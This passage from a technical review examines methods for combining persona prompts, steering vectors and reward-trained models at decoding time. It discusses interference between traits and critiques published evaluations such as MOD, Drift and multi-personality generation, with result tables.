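Most studies of combined traits insert trained vectors into the network or add steering vectors to its activations, rather than adding logits. Later layers then transform the sum before it reaches the logits. The losses they report when traits are combined are evidence about traits that overlap, but the exact sizes may not carry over to persona contrasts.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, compared controlling one attribute with controlling two. The task was to write restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, positive or negative, and a given cuisine out of three. Classifiers scored the results. The figures in brackets show the change from controlling each attribute alone.

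| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Cuisine accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.5 (+0.1) | 51.4 (−46.0) | 617 (+253) |
| Prefix-tuning | 47.5 (−37.3) | 69.1 (−9.4) | 147 (+125) |
| Distributional Lens | 77.5 (−17.2) | 67.0 (−15.0) | 53 (+20) |
| Prompt Gating | 84.8 (−10.9) | 75.0 (−8.0) | 22 (+0.1) |

GeDi is the closest of these to a sum of contrasts, because it adjusts next-token probabilities with small language models that have learned each attribute. Prefix-tuning learns a set of vectors for each attribute and inserts them at every layer. Prompt Gating, Huang and colleagues' own method, scales down its inserted vectors with trained gates. The remaining method trains the attributes together. Its paper, *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022), attributes such losses to interference between controllers. It also distinguishes a point midway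 between the typical texts of each attribute from the region where texts have both, much as the geometric mean differs from the conjunction.

GeDi's figures suggest that combining the two attributes preserved one and weakened the other, but the sentiment score is doubtful. Human raters gave its sentiment 1.67 out of 5, the lowest of the three systems they judged, and its perplexity was already 364 with a single attribute. Scores from this period generally warrant caution. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-tested twelve systems, including GeDi and DExperts, on shared data with three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. Most results were worse than those in the original papers.

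Accuracy generally fell further as Huang and colleagues added attributes. Prompt Gating's accuracy on cuisine was 83% when cuisine was the only attribute, 75% with sentiment added, and 63% with verb tense added as well. It stayed at 63% when the text also had to include given keywords. With prefix-tuning, adding the keyword requirement lowered cuisine accuracy from 54% to 33%, the same as guessing.

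In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) combined steering vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B to see which traits clash. They used the highest strength they had tested for each vector, and an automated judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40.

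The vectors in the 40 pairs that collapsed had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, higher than in the pairs that combined well (0.13) or had a dominant trait (−0.02), which is the opposite of what we'd expect if opposed directions caused the collapses. The collapses could have happened because the sum counts a shared component twice and pushes the activations too far, but Zeng and colleagues didn't try lower strengths. All 40 collapses involved two traits that the model doesn't normally show, such as evil and sarcasm. When the model normally showed one of the traits, such as conscientiousness, the worst outcome was the loss of one trait.

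*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the benefit of plain addition shrinks as more traits are combined. Its "geometric gain" is the geometric mean of the changes in trait scores, which are on a 0 to 10 scale, and it counts as negative unless every trait improves. For conversational tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the gain fell from 2.52 with one tone to 0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. Some tones opposed each other (concise and expert had a cosine similarity of −0.45) and others overlapped (casual and empathetic had 0.46).

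Addition can work when the attributes have little in common. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined vectors for output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests in four models, and found that the vectors add reliably if each is applied at a suitable layer and strength.

Yang and colleagues tested a weighted average of log-probabilities from differently prompted copies of Llama-2-7B, the closest method to summing logits. They used conflicting prompts, with one asking for a very positive film review and another asking for inoffensive text with a slightly negative sentiment. The average scored 0.533 for positive sentiment. Their own method, which gives more weight to a prompted model's log-probability when that model assigns a token a low probability, scored 0.556.

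The deliberate conflict seems to have lowered the plain average's score very little, however. When the second prompt asked for a slightly *positive* sentiment instead, that score rose by less than one point. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from resolving the conflict. The new weights also add up to more than one for unlikely tokens, which sharpens the distribution much as a lower temperature would. This probably explains part of the fall in perplexity from 15.5 to 6.6.

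### Rebalancing the strengths

The simplest fix is to raise the strength of the weakened contrast. In the invitation example, adding the warm-minus-cold contrast at a strength of only 0.055 brings warm replies back to 30%, and 98% of replies remain formal. The added warmth barely reduces formality because a reply can be both formal and warm.

The three-token example has no such setting because the program can pick only one token, so rebalancing the strengths only determines which persona is weakened. Raising the first contrast's strength to 1.5 gives A and B 50% each, and raising it to 2 gives A 73% and B 27%.

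Each strength also affects the others, so the search gets harder with every persona. A fixed rule avoids the search but weakens the traits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tests several rules for combining vectors, using 36 writing preferences such as alliteration and a formal tone. The table gives the average change in a trait's score when steering for two traits instead of one, followed by the coherence of the text. Traits and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100.

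| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B: trait score / coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: trait score / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9 / 47.9 | −19.9 / 65.0 |
| Vectors at different layers | −26.6 / 40.5 | −18.9 / 47.7 |
| Overlap removed | −28.5 / 36.8 | −15.7 / 56.0 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 16 | −40.1 / 97.0 | −25.7 / 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 20 | −20.1 / 75.9 | −22.7 / 87.6 |

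Every rule lost at least 15 points. Scaling the vectors to equal length kept the text coherent, partly because averaging weakens each trait's effect as more traits are added. With four traits, most of the rules produced text that showed the traits barely or not at all. Requiring the strengths of persona contrasts to add up to one would shrink each persona's share in the same way.

### Changing the reference

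A better reference can remove a shared component without weakening what is distinctive about each persona. For the two science readers, a developer could use a plain prompt about science as the reference, s(x), and add the contrast between that prompt and the base once. The formula becomes

p₀ · (s/p₀) · (p₁/s) · (p₂/s) = p₁·p₂/s

If the science prompt gives "tensors" and "magnets" 40% each and "gardens" 20%, the result is 37.5% each for "tensors" and "magnets" and 25% for "gardens". This is the true conjunction from the earlier version of the example. The original sum gave "gardens" 2%.

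The same fix works for the three personas that are each a little less accurate than the default assistant. If the reference is a plain character who is accurate in 80% of replies, the ratio of each persona to the reference is 1 for accuracy, so accuracy stays at the assistant's 90%.

Someone has to identify the shared component and write a reference prompt that contains it as strongly as the personas do. Changing the reference also doesn't stop the combination from favoring bland tokens, because each persona really does assign low probability to the other's vocabulary.

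### Removing the shared component by calculation

Orthogonalising is an attempt to find the overlap automatically. It subtracts from the second contrast the part that the first one predicts:

c₂ − β·c₁, with β = Cov(c₁, c₂) / Var(c₁)

The remainder is uncorrelated with c₁, so raising its strength has no first-order effect on the first contrast's average. But the terms of the full sum can be regrouped:

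w₁·c₁ + w₂·(c₂ − β·c₁) = (w₁ − β·w₂)·c₁ + w₂·c₂

This is the original sum with a different strength for the first contrast. Adjusting the strengths of two contrasts can therefore give the same result as orthogonalising them, though orthogonalising does suggest a value to try. In the three-token example, β is zero under the uniform base, so orthogonalising changes nothing. If β is computed with the first contrast already applied, it is −0.94, which almost doubles the first contrast's strength. A's probability then recovers to 71%, but the probability of B, the second persona's token, falls from 73% to 29%.

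Subtracting the average of all the contrasts has a similar weakness. With n contrasts at strength one, a developer might subtract their average n − 1 times to count the common part only once. This leaves each contrast at strength 1/n, which weakens the distinctive parts as much as the common one.

Experiments with orthogonalising vectors, which removes their overlap, have had mixed results. Ogasawara and colleagues found that it raised warmth from 30.0 to 42.0 with no loss on sycophancy, but warmth was still far below the 61.5 measured without steering. According to their formulas, the total change to the activations is still a combination of the two original vectors, so the gain must come from using different amounts of each. In Subbiah and colleagues' comparison, orthogonalising gave the smallest loss of expression on Llama but the least coherent text on Qwen. They could apply it only to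 pairs of vectors tuned for the same layer, so they steered the other pairs at different layers.

### Steering only some tokens

Two personas can also alternate within a reply. Suppose a reply consists of two tokens from the three-token example, and the reader wants one A and one B. The reply contains both A and B 39% of the time when both contrasts apply at both positions, and 79% of the time when the first contrast applies at one position and the second at the other.

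A program that steers several traits needs a rule for choosing which ones to correct at each token. Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, corrects a wanted trait only when the model's activation points away from it. ORBIT also rotates the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps the activation's length fixed. On a set of personality traits with Qwen2.5-7B, its geometric gain was 1.29 for two traits and 0.61 for three, compared with 0.23 and 0.06 for plain addition.

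With three conversational tones, though, plain addition scored slightly higher on average than ORBIT on two of the three models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of choosing tokens, because ORBIT changes the steering method too. For logits, a comparable rule could add up each persona's contrast over the text so far and apply only the contrast with the lowest total.

Taking turns works well for traits that a few words can establish, such as a pirate's greeting or a solicitor's caveat. It works less well for formality, since a single casual sentence can spoil a formal letter. The resulting distribution also no longer follows from Bayes' rule, even if the traits are independent given every prefix. The union operator has a similar drawback, because a token needs the support of only one persona. In Yang and colleagues' test, it scored 0.442 for positive sentiment, well below the plain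 average.

Whatever rule the program uses, each persona's run has to continue text that the combination wrote. After a few sentences of mixed pirate and solicitor prose, the model with only the solicitor's prompt is continuing a letter that no solicitor would write, so its contrast may no longer measure caution alone. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes the corresponding problem with steering vectors inside a network. Each vector is computed from unsteered activations, so it may no longer match its trait once an earlier vector has changed those activations.

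## What tests of combined contrasts in language models show

Only experiments can show how much interference matters in ordinary replies. Since 2023, several groups have combined persona prompts or trait-specific models at each token and scored the resulting text. None of them reported how many replies had all the requested traits at once, the figure a developer most needs when building an adviser that is both cautious and terse.

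### What a fair test needs

To test the cautious and terse contrasts, an experimenter could generate replies to the same questions in five ways: with the base model, with each contrast alone, with both contrasts, and with a joint prompt that asks for caution and brevity. The first four show the interaction, which is how much each contrast changes the other's effect. Comparing the combined contrasts with the joint prompt shows whether they are worth the extra computation, since a prompt needs only one run of the model per token. If the contrasts have strengths above one, the experimenter should also contrast the joint prompt with the base model at the same strength. Otherwise the combined contrasts might do better only because the higher strength exaggerates the traits.

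The test also needs to be run at several strengths. Two contrasts at strength one usually move the text further from the base than either does alone, so a single setting can make the sum look good on traits and bad on fluency. A fairer comparison sets each method to the same level of fluency and then counts the traits that appear in the text. Perplexity alone is a poor measure of fluency here, because well-written pirate speech is also improbable under the base model.

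A high success rate on each trait is weak evidence that replies show all the traits at once. If half the replies contain a warning and half are short, the two traits could occur together in anywhere from none to half of the replies. In the mushroom example, the mixture, the geometric mean and the minimum of the two personas each produce a warning in 50% of replies and a short reply 50% of the time. Replies with both traits make up 16% of the total for the mixture, 25% for the geometric mean and 40% for the minimum.

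Lorandi and Belz raise the same objection to earlier work on controlled text generation, which usually averages the scores for the separate attributes. In their comparison of twelve systems, they also count the texts that have both the requested sentiment and topic. Each system continues every opening once for each of the eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics. A system that ignored the request would therefore get the sentiment right 50% of the time, the topic 25% and both 12.5%. Multi CTG, which merges learned vectors for the two attributes, scored 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5%. It did no better than chance, though its average of 37.5% could be mistaken for partial success.

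Lorandi and Belz tested the two systems closest to persona contrasts, DExperts and GeDi, on one attribute at a time. GeDi produced the requested sentiment in 91% of texts and DExperts in 50.4%, which is chance level, although DExperts had steered sentiment well in its own paper. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's published code unchanged, so a fault in the code or in how they ran it could explain the DExperts result.

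### Fine-grained control with language model arithmetic

Dekoninck and colleagues ran an early test of several prompts at once in 2023. They wrote two formulas for a chatbot, in which M(happy) stands for the log-probabilities of the model when prompted to be happy:

F₁ = λ₁·M(happy) + λ₂·M(simple) + λ₃·union( M(helpful), M(sports) ) + (1 − λ₃)·M(helpful)

F₂ = M(helpful) + λ₄·union( M(helpful), M(formal) ) + λ₅·C(educational) + λ₆·M(simple)

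The union is again the higher of the two probabilities, and C is a classifier for educational content. The researchers varied one λ at a time, kept the others at 1, and had the model complete 1,000 tasks from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Separate classifiers scored how strongly the replies showed the attribute being tested.

Each attribute increased smoothly with its share of the total weight, and for all but sports the increase was close to linear. A developer can therefore raise or lower an attribute fairly predictably while other prompts are active. The highest perplexity for any setting was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the least fluent of the five prompted models. Fluency fell slightly when the educational classifier had its highest weights.

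However, most of these terms are not persona contrasts. The happy and simple prompts enter F₁ without a reference, and the method divides by the total weight, so they are terms in a weighted geometric mean. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 would cut the simple prompt's share from a third to a sixth. The experiment plots happiness against the happy prompt's share but does not plot simplicity, which may have fallen as that share rose.

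The sports terms do form a contrast. They can be regrouped as

M(helpful) + λ₃ · ( union( M(helpful), M(sports) ) − M(helpful) )

which has the helpful prompt as its reference. After division by the total weight, the strength of this contrast equals the relative strength on the graph's horizontal axis. Sports content rose substantially only at strengths above one, where it also exceeded the level that an ordinary sports prompt reached. The one true contrast in F₁ was therefore the one without a linear curve, although the union may be partly responsible for that.

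Dekoninck and colleagues scored each attribute separately and did not count how many replies were happy, simple and about sports all at once. They compared the sum with a joint prompt side by side only on the question about UFOs. The sum produced a reply mostly in the human character, and the prompt asking for both characters produced an alien reply, so neither method combined the two.

Formulas that combine several models can also be run much faster. Some of the terms are used to propose several tokens, and the remaining terms check them all in one run. Rejected tokens are redrawn so that the final distribution stays the same. Two formulas, each with four prompted models, needed 1.32 and 1.44 model runs per token instead of 4, and the time per token fell from 97 milliseconds to 43 and 46. The speedup shrinks as the strengths increase, because more of the proposed tokens are rejected.

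### Seven contrasts at once

The closest published test of a sum of persona contrasts comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*. They wanted to adapt a chatbot to a user's tastes without asking the user to describe them. The formula for each token is

softmax( z + (1/β) · Σᵢ pᵢ · ( z(attribute i) − z(neutral) ) )

where z is the logits of a large model. A smaller model supplies the contrasts, which compare a prompt such as "You are an emotional AI assistant" with "You are an AI assistant". The strengths are pᵢ/β, and some can be negative.

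The program calculates the weights pᵢ from pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. For each attribute, it computes the contrast for the preferred reply, subtracts the contrast for the rejected one, and adds up the differences over all pairs. The weights are proportional to these totals. For one user, who used chatbots only to learn a language, "concise" had a value of 1.46 and "old-fashioned" −1.19. The program tries about 40 attributes and steers with the seven whose weights are largest in absolute value.

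Kim and colleagues tested the method on invented users, for whom GPT-4 had chosen between thousands of pairs of replies. With 100 of these choices per user, the steered replies beat the unsteered model's in 61% to 63% of comparisons. The range covers two pairs of models and two judges, one of them a reward model trained on all of a user's choices. Picking the best of ten replies with a reward model trained on the same 100 choices won only 52% to 54%.

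This is good evidence that a weighted sum of several contrasts can move replies in a useful direction. It doesn't show that the replies had all seven attributes, because the judges assessed only how well each reply suited the user overall. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest contrast alone or a prompt listing the seven attributes, so their results don't show whether summing the contrasts works better than either.

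Steering raised the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. The large model usually gives nearly all the probability to one token, and the contrasts shifted some of it to alternatives. Kim and colleagues warn that this makes unreliable tokens more likely and recommend discarding improbable tokens before sampling.

### Adding rewards

A sum of log ratios can also represent a trade-off between goals. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from models that a developer has trained to earn a high reward, such as a score for harmlessness or humour. The training also penalises each model for moving away from the original model p₀. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the ideal result of training on reward Rᵢ is

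pᵢ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( Rᵢ(x) / β )

Taking logarithms gives

β · log( pᵢ(x) / p₀(x) ) = Rᵢ(x) + constant

The contrast between the trained model and the original model, p₀, therefore represents the reward. To pursue a weighted sum of rewards, multi-objective decoding (MOD) adds the contrasts, with the same weights, to the log-probabilities of p₀. Because the weights sum to one, p₀ cancels, leaving the weighted geometric mean of the trained models. MOD picks the token with the highest combined score at each step.

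When rewards are summed, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a reply that scores 4 for harmlessness and 0 for humour has the same total as one that scores 2 for each. This trade-off is explicit in the derivation of MOD, where the goal is to find the reply most likely under the original model among those whose weighted total reaches a single threshold, whereas a conjunction would set a separate threshold for each reward.

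In the Bayes argument, the log ratio is the logarithm of a probability, which has an upper limit. If P(formal|x) rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a reply's score goes up by less than 0.1, but if P(warm|x) falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score goes down by 2.2. Extra formality therefore can't make up for missing warmth. The log ratio between opposed prompts has no such limit, so when several of these contrasts are summed, a high score on one can partly make up for a low score on another.

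Shi and colleagues plot the average of one reward against the average of another for a range of weights. On summaries and on a helpful-assistant task, MOD generally gave better trade-offs than averaging the models' parameters. It did worse than retraining a model on the combined reward when the goals were harmlessness and humour. Because the plots show averages, a point halfway along the curve could come from replies that are each moderately harmless and moderately funny, or from a mixture of harmless replies and funny ones.

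They also combined three models trained for coding, safety and general answer quality. The table gives scores on separate benchmarks. Higher is better on all of them except toxicity.

| Model, or weights for coding / safety / quality | General reasoning | School mathematics | Coding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
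| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the combination was worse at coding than any of the three models, including the coding specialist. With three quarters of the weight on the specialist, it was better at coding than the specialist alone but worse at mathematics than either of the other two models. Combining the models improved general reasoning at every setting. An equal split was a poor default here, and no setting was best at everything.

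Another experiment used negative weights to contrast two models, one trained on judgements of which reply was better and the other on judgements of which was safer. Subtracting the safety-trained model raised the helpfulness score from 7.28 to 8.68 at weights of 4 and −3, but the score fell to 7.49 at 5 and −4. The harmlessness score fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88. Making a contrast too strong can therefore weaken even its intended effect.

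### Multi-personality generation

In *Multi-Personality Generation of LLMs at Decoding-time*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on MOD for personalities. They trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each trait, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. At generation time, a reference model proposes four tokens. For each trait i, the program divides the trait model's probability for those tokens by the reference model's to get a ratio rᵢ. It then accepts the four tokens with probability proportional to Σᵢ αᵢ·rᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight of trait i. If it rejects them, it tries the first three, then the first two, and so on.

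The derivation starts with the same sum of rewards as MOD, which leads to the product Πᵢ rᵢ^αᵢ. The paper's equation 9 then drops the exponential that turns log ratios back into ratios, because this doesn't change the order of the candidates. But the chance of accepting a candidate depends on the size of its score, not only on its rank. Equation 10 then replaces the weighted sum of (log rᵢ + 1) with the weighted sum of rᵢ.

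This replacement is accurate only when the ratios are close to one. For a ratio of 1.1, log r + 1 is 1.095, but for a ratio of 4 it is 2.39 and for a ratio of 1/4 it is −0.39. Multiplying the reference p₀ by the new score gives

p₀(x) · Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(x) / p₀(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(x)

which is a mixture. In the mushroom example, a long reply with a warning has a ratio of 4 for the cautious persona and 1/4 for the terse one. With equal weights, the product leaves that reply's score unchanged, while the mixture multiplies it by 2.125. Any gains from this method are therefore not evidence for a product of experts.

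The method makes a new decision every few tokens, whereas a mixture of whole replies would make one decision per reply. With exact sampling, this would be like choosing a persona at random for each short stretch of text. A long reply could show several traits because different personas would write different parts of it.

One result suggests that the program departs from its formulas. In an exact sampler, the choice of reference would not matter, because p₀ cancels in the equation above. But when Chen and colleagues used a trait model instead of the base as the reference, the role-playing score rose from 3.91 to 4.17, even though they had not tuned the weights for this score.

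The other concerns the personality type INFJ (introverted, intuitive, feeling and judging). The best weights found were 1 for extraversion, 0 for sensing, −9 for thinking and −3 for judging. The weights for extraversion and judging have the wrong sign for INFJ. If all the models give a stretch of text the same probability, every ratio is 1 and the total score is −11. The stated rule always rejects that score, so a program that followed it could hardly write ordinary sentences.

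GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the target personality and how natural they sounded. The first three columns average the scores for three personality types. The role-playing column covers a different task, in which the model had to match a user's background and character.

| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice | Personality questionnaire | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
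| Unsteered model | 3.45 | 2.81 | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Prompt describing the traits | 3.54 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 3.80 |
| Single-trait models, average | 3.81 | 2.04 | 3.49 | 4.07 |
| Averaged parameters | 3.69 | 2.92 | 3.09 | 3.90 |
| MOD | 3.89 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| New method, base as reference | 3.79 | 3.06 | 3.16 | 3.91 |
| New method, trait model as reference | 4.24 | 2.85 | 3.79 | 4.17 |

The new method had the highest overall score on the three personality tasks and roughly tied with MOD on role-playing. The headline improvement of 16% to 18% is over the unsteered model. The gain over averaged parameters, the best of the other methods overall, was 12% with GPT-4o as the judge and 7% with DeepSeek-R1.

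MOD, which does use a product, beat the new method with the base as reference on every task except multiple choice, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same ranking. The trait models were already poor at multiple-choice questions, and so is a product of them. On the other tasks, GPT-4o rated MOD only 0.07 to 0.10 points above the average single-trait model, and the separately trained models already had most of the advantage over prompting.

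The comparison includes a prompt for the traits, the single-trait models and two ways of combining them, which is more than most studies include. But the judges scored how closely each reply resembled a personality overall. A reply could score fairly well by being very extraverted but barely showing the other three traits, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many replies showed all four.

### Counting the worst trait, and summing inside the network

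Some related methods have stricter tests. FUDGE's couplets counted as successes only if they met all three requirements, but FUDGE uses trained predictors rather than persona contrasts. The physicist-and-author experiment compared how a product and a joint prompt ranked completions, but it did not count successes.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the reward for whichever goal a method serves worst. If this lowest reward is high, no goal has been completely neglected, which a high average does not guarantee. The goals were up to ten values, rights and duties that a person might weigh in a moral decision. Changing the weights during generation to help the worst-served goal gave better results than equal weights, but the lowest reward fell under both methods as the number of goals grew.

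Some other recent work uses only one contrast at a time, so it does not test a sum. Bi and colleagues evaluated helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on separate benchmarks, and describe general control over several behaviours as an open challenge. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses character profiles with 28 fields, but subtracts a single reduced profile from the full one.

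Adding outputs inside the network has had some success when the combined parts control the same attribute. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) trained small add-on modules and summed their outputs within each layer. Three modules for Llama 3.1 8B were trained to control sentiment, each on a different set of reviews. Separately, they produced the requested sentiment in 85% to 92% of texts on the three review datasets. Adding their outputs raised this to 95%, while averaging them gave 89%. Because all three modules control sentiment, this gain is only weak evidence about combining personas that push towards different attributes.
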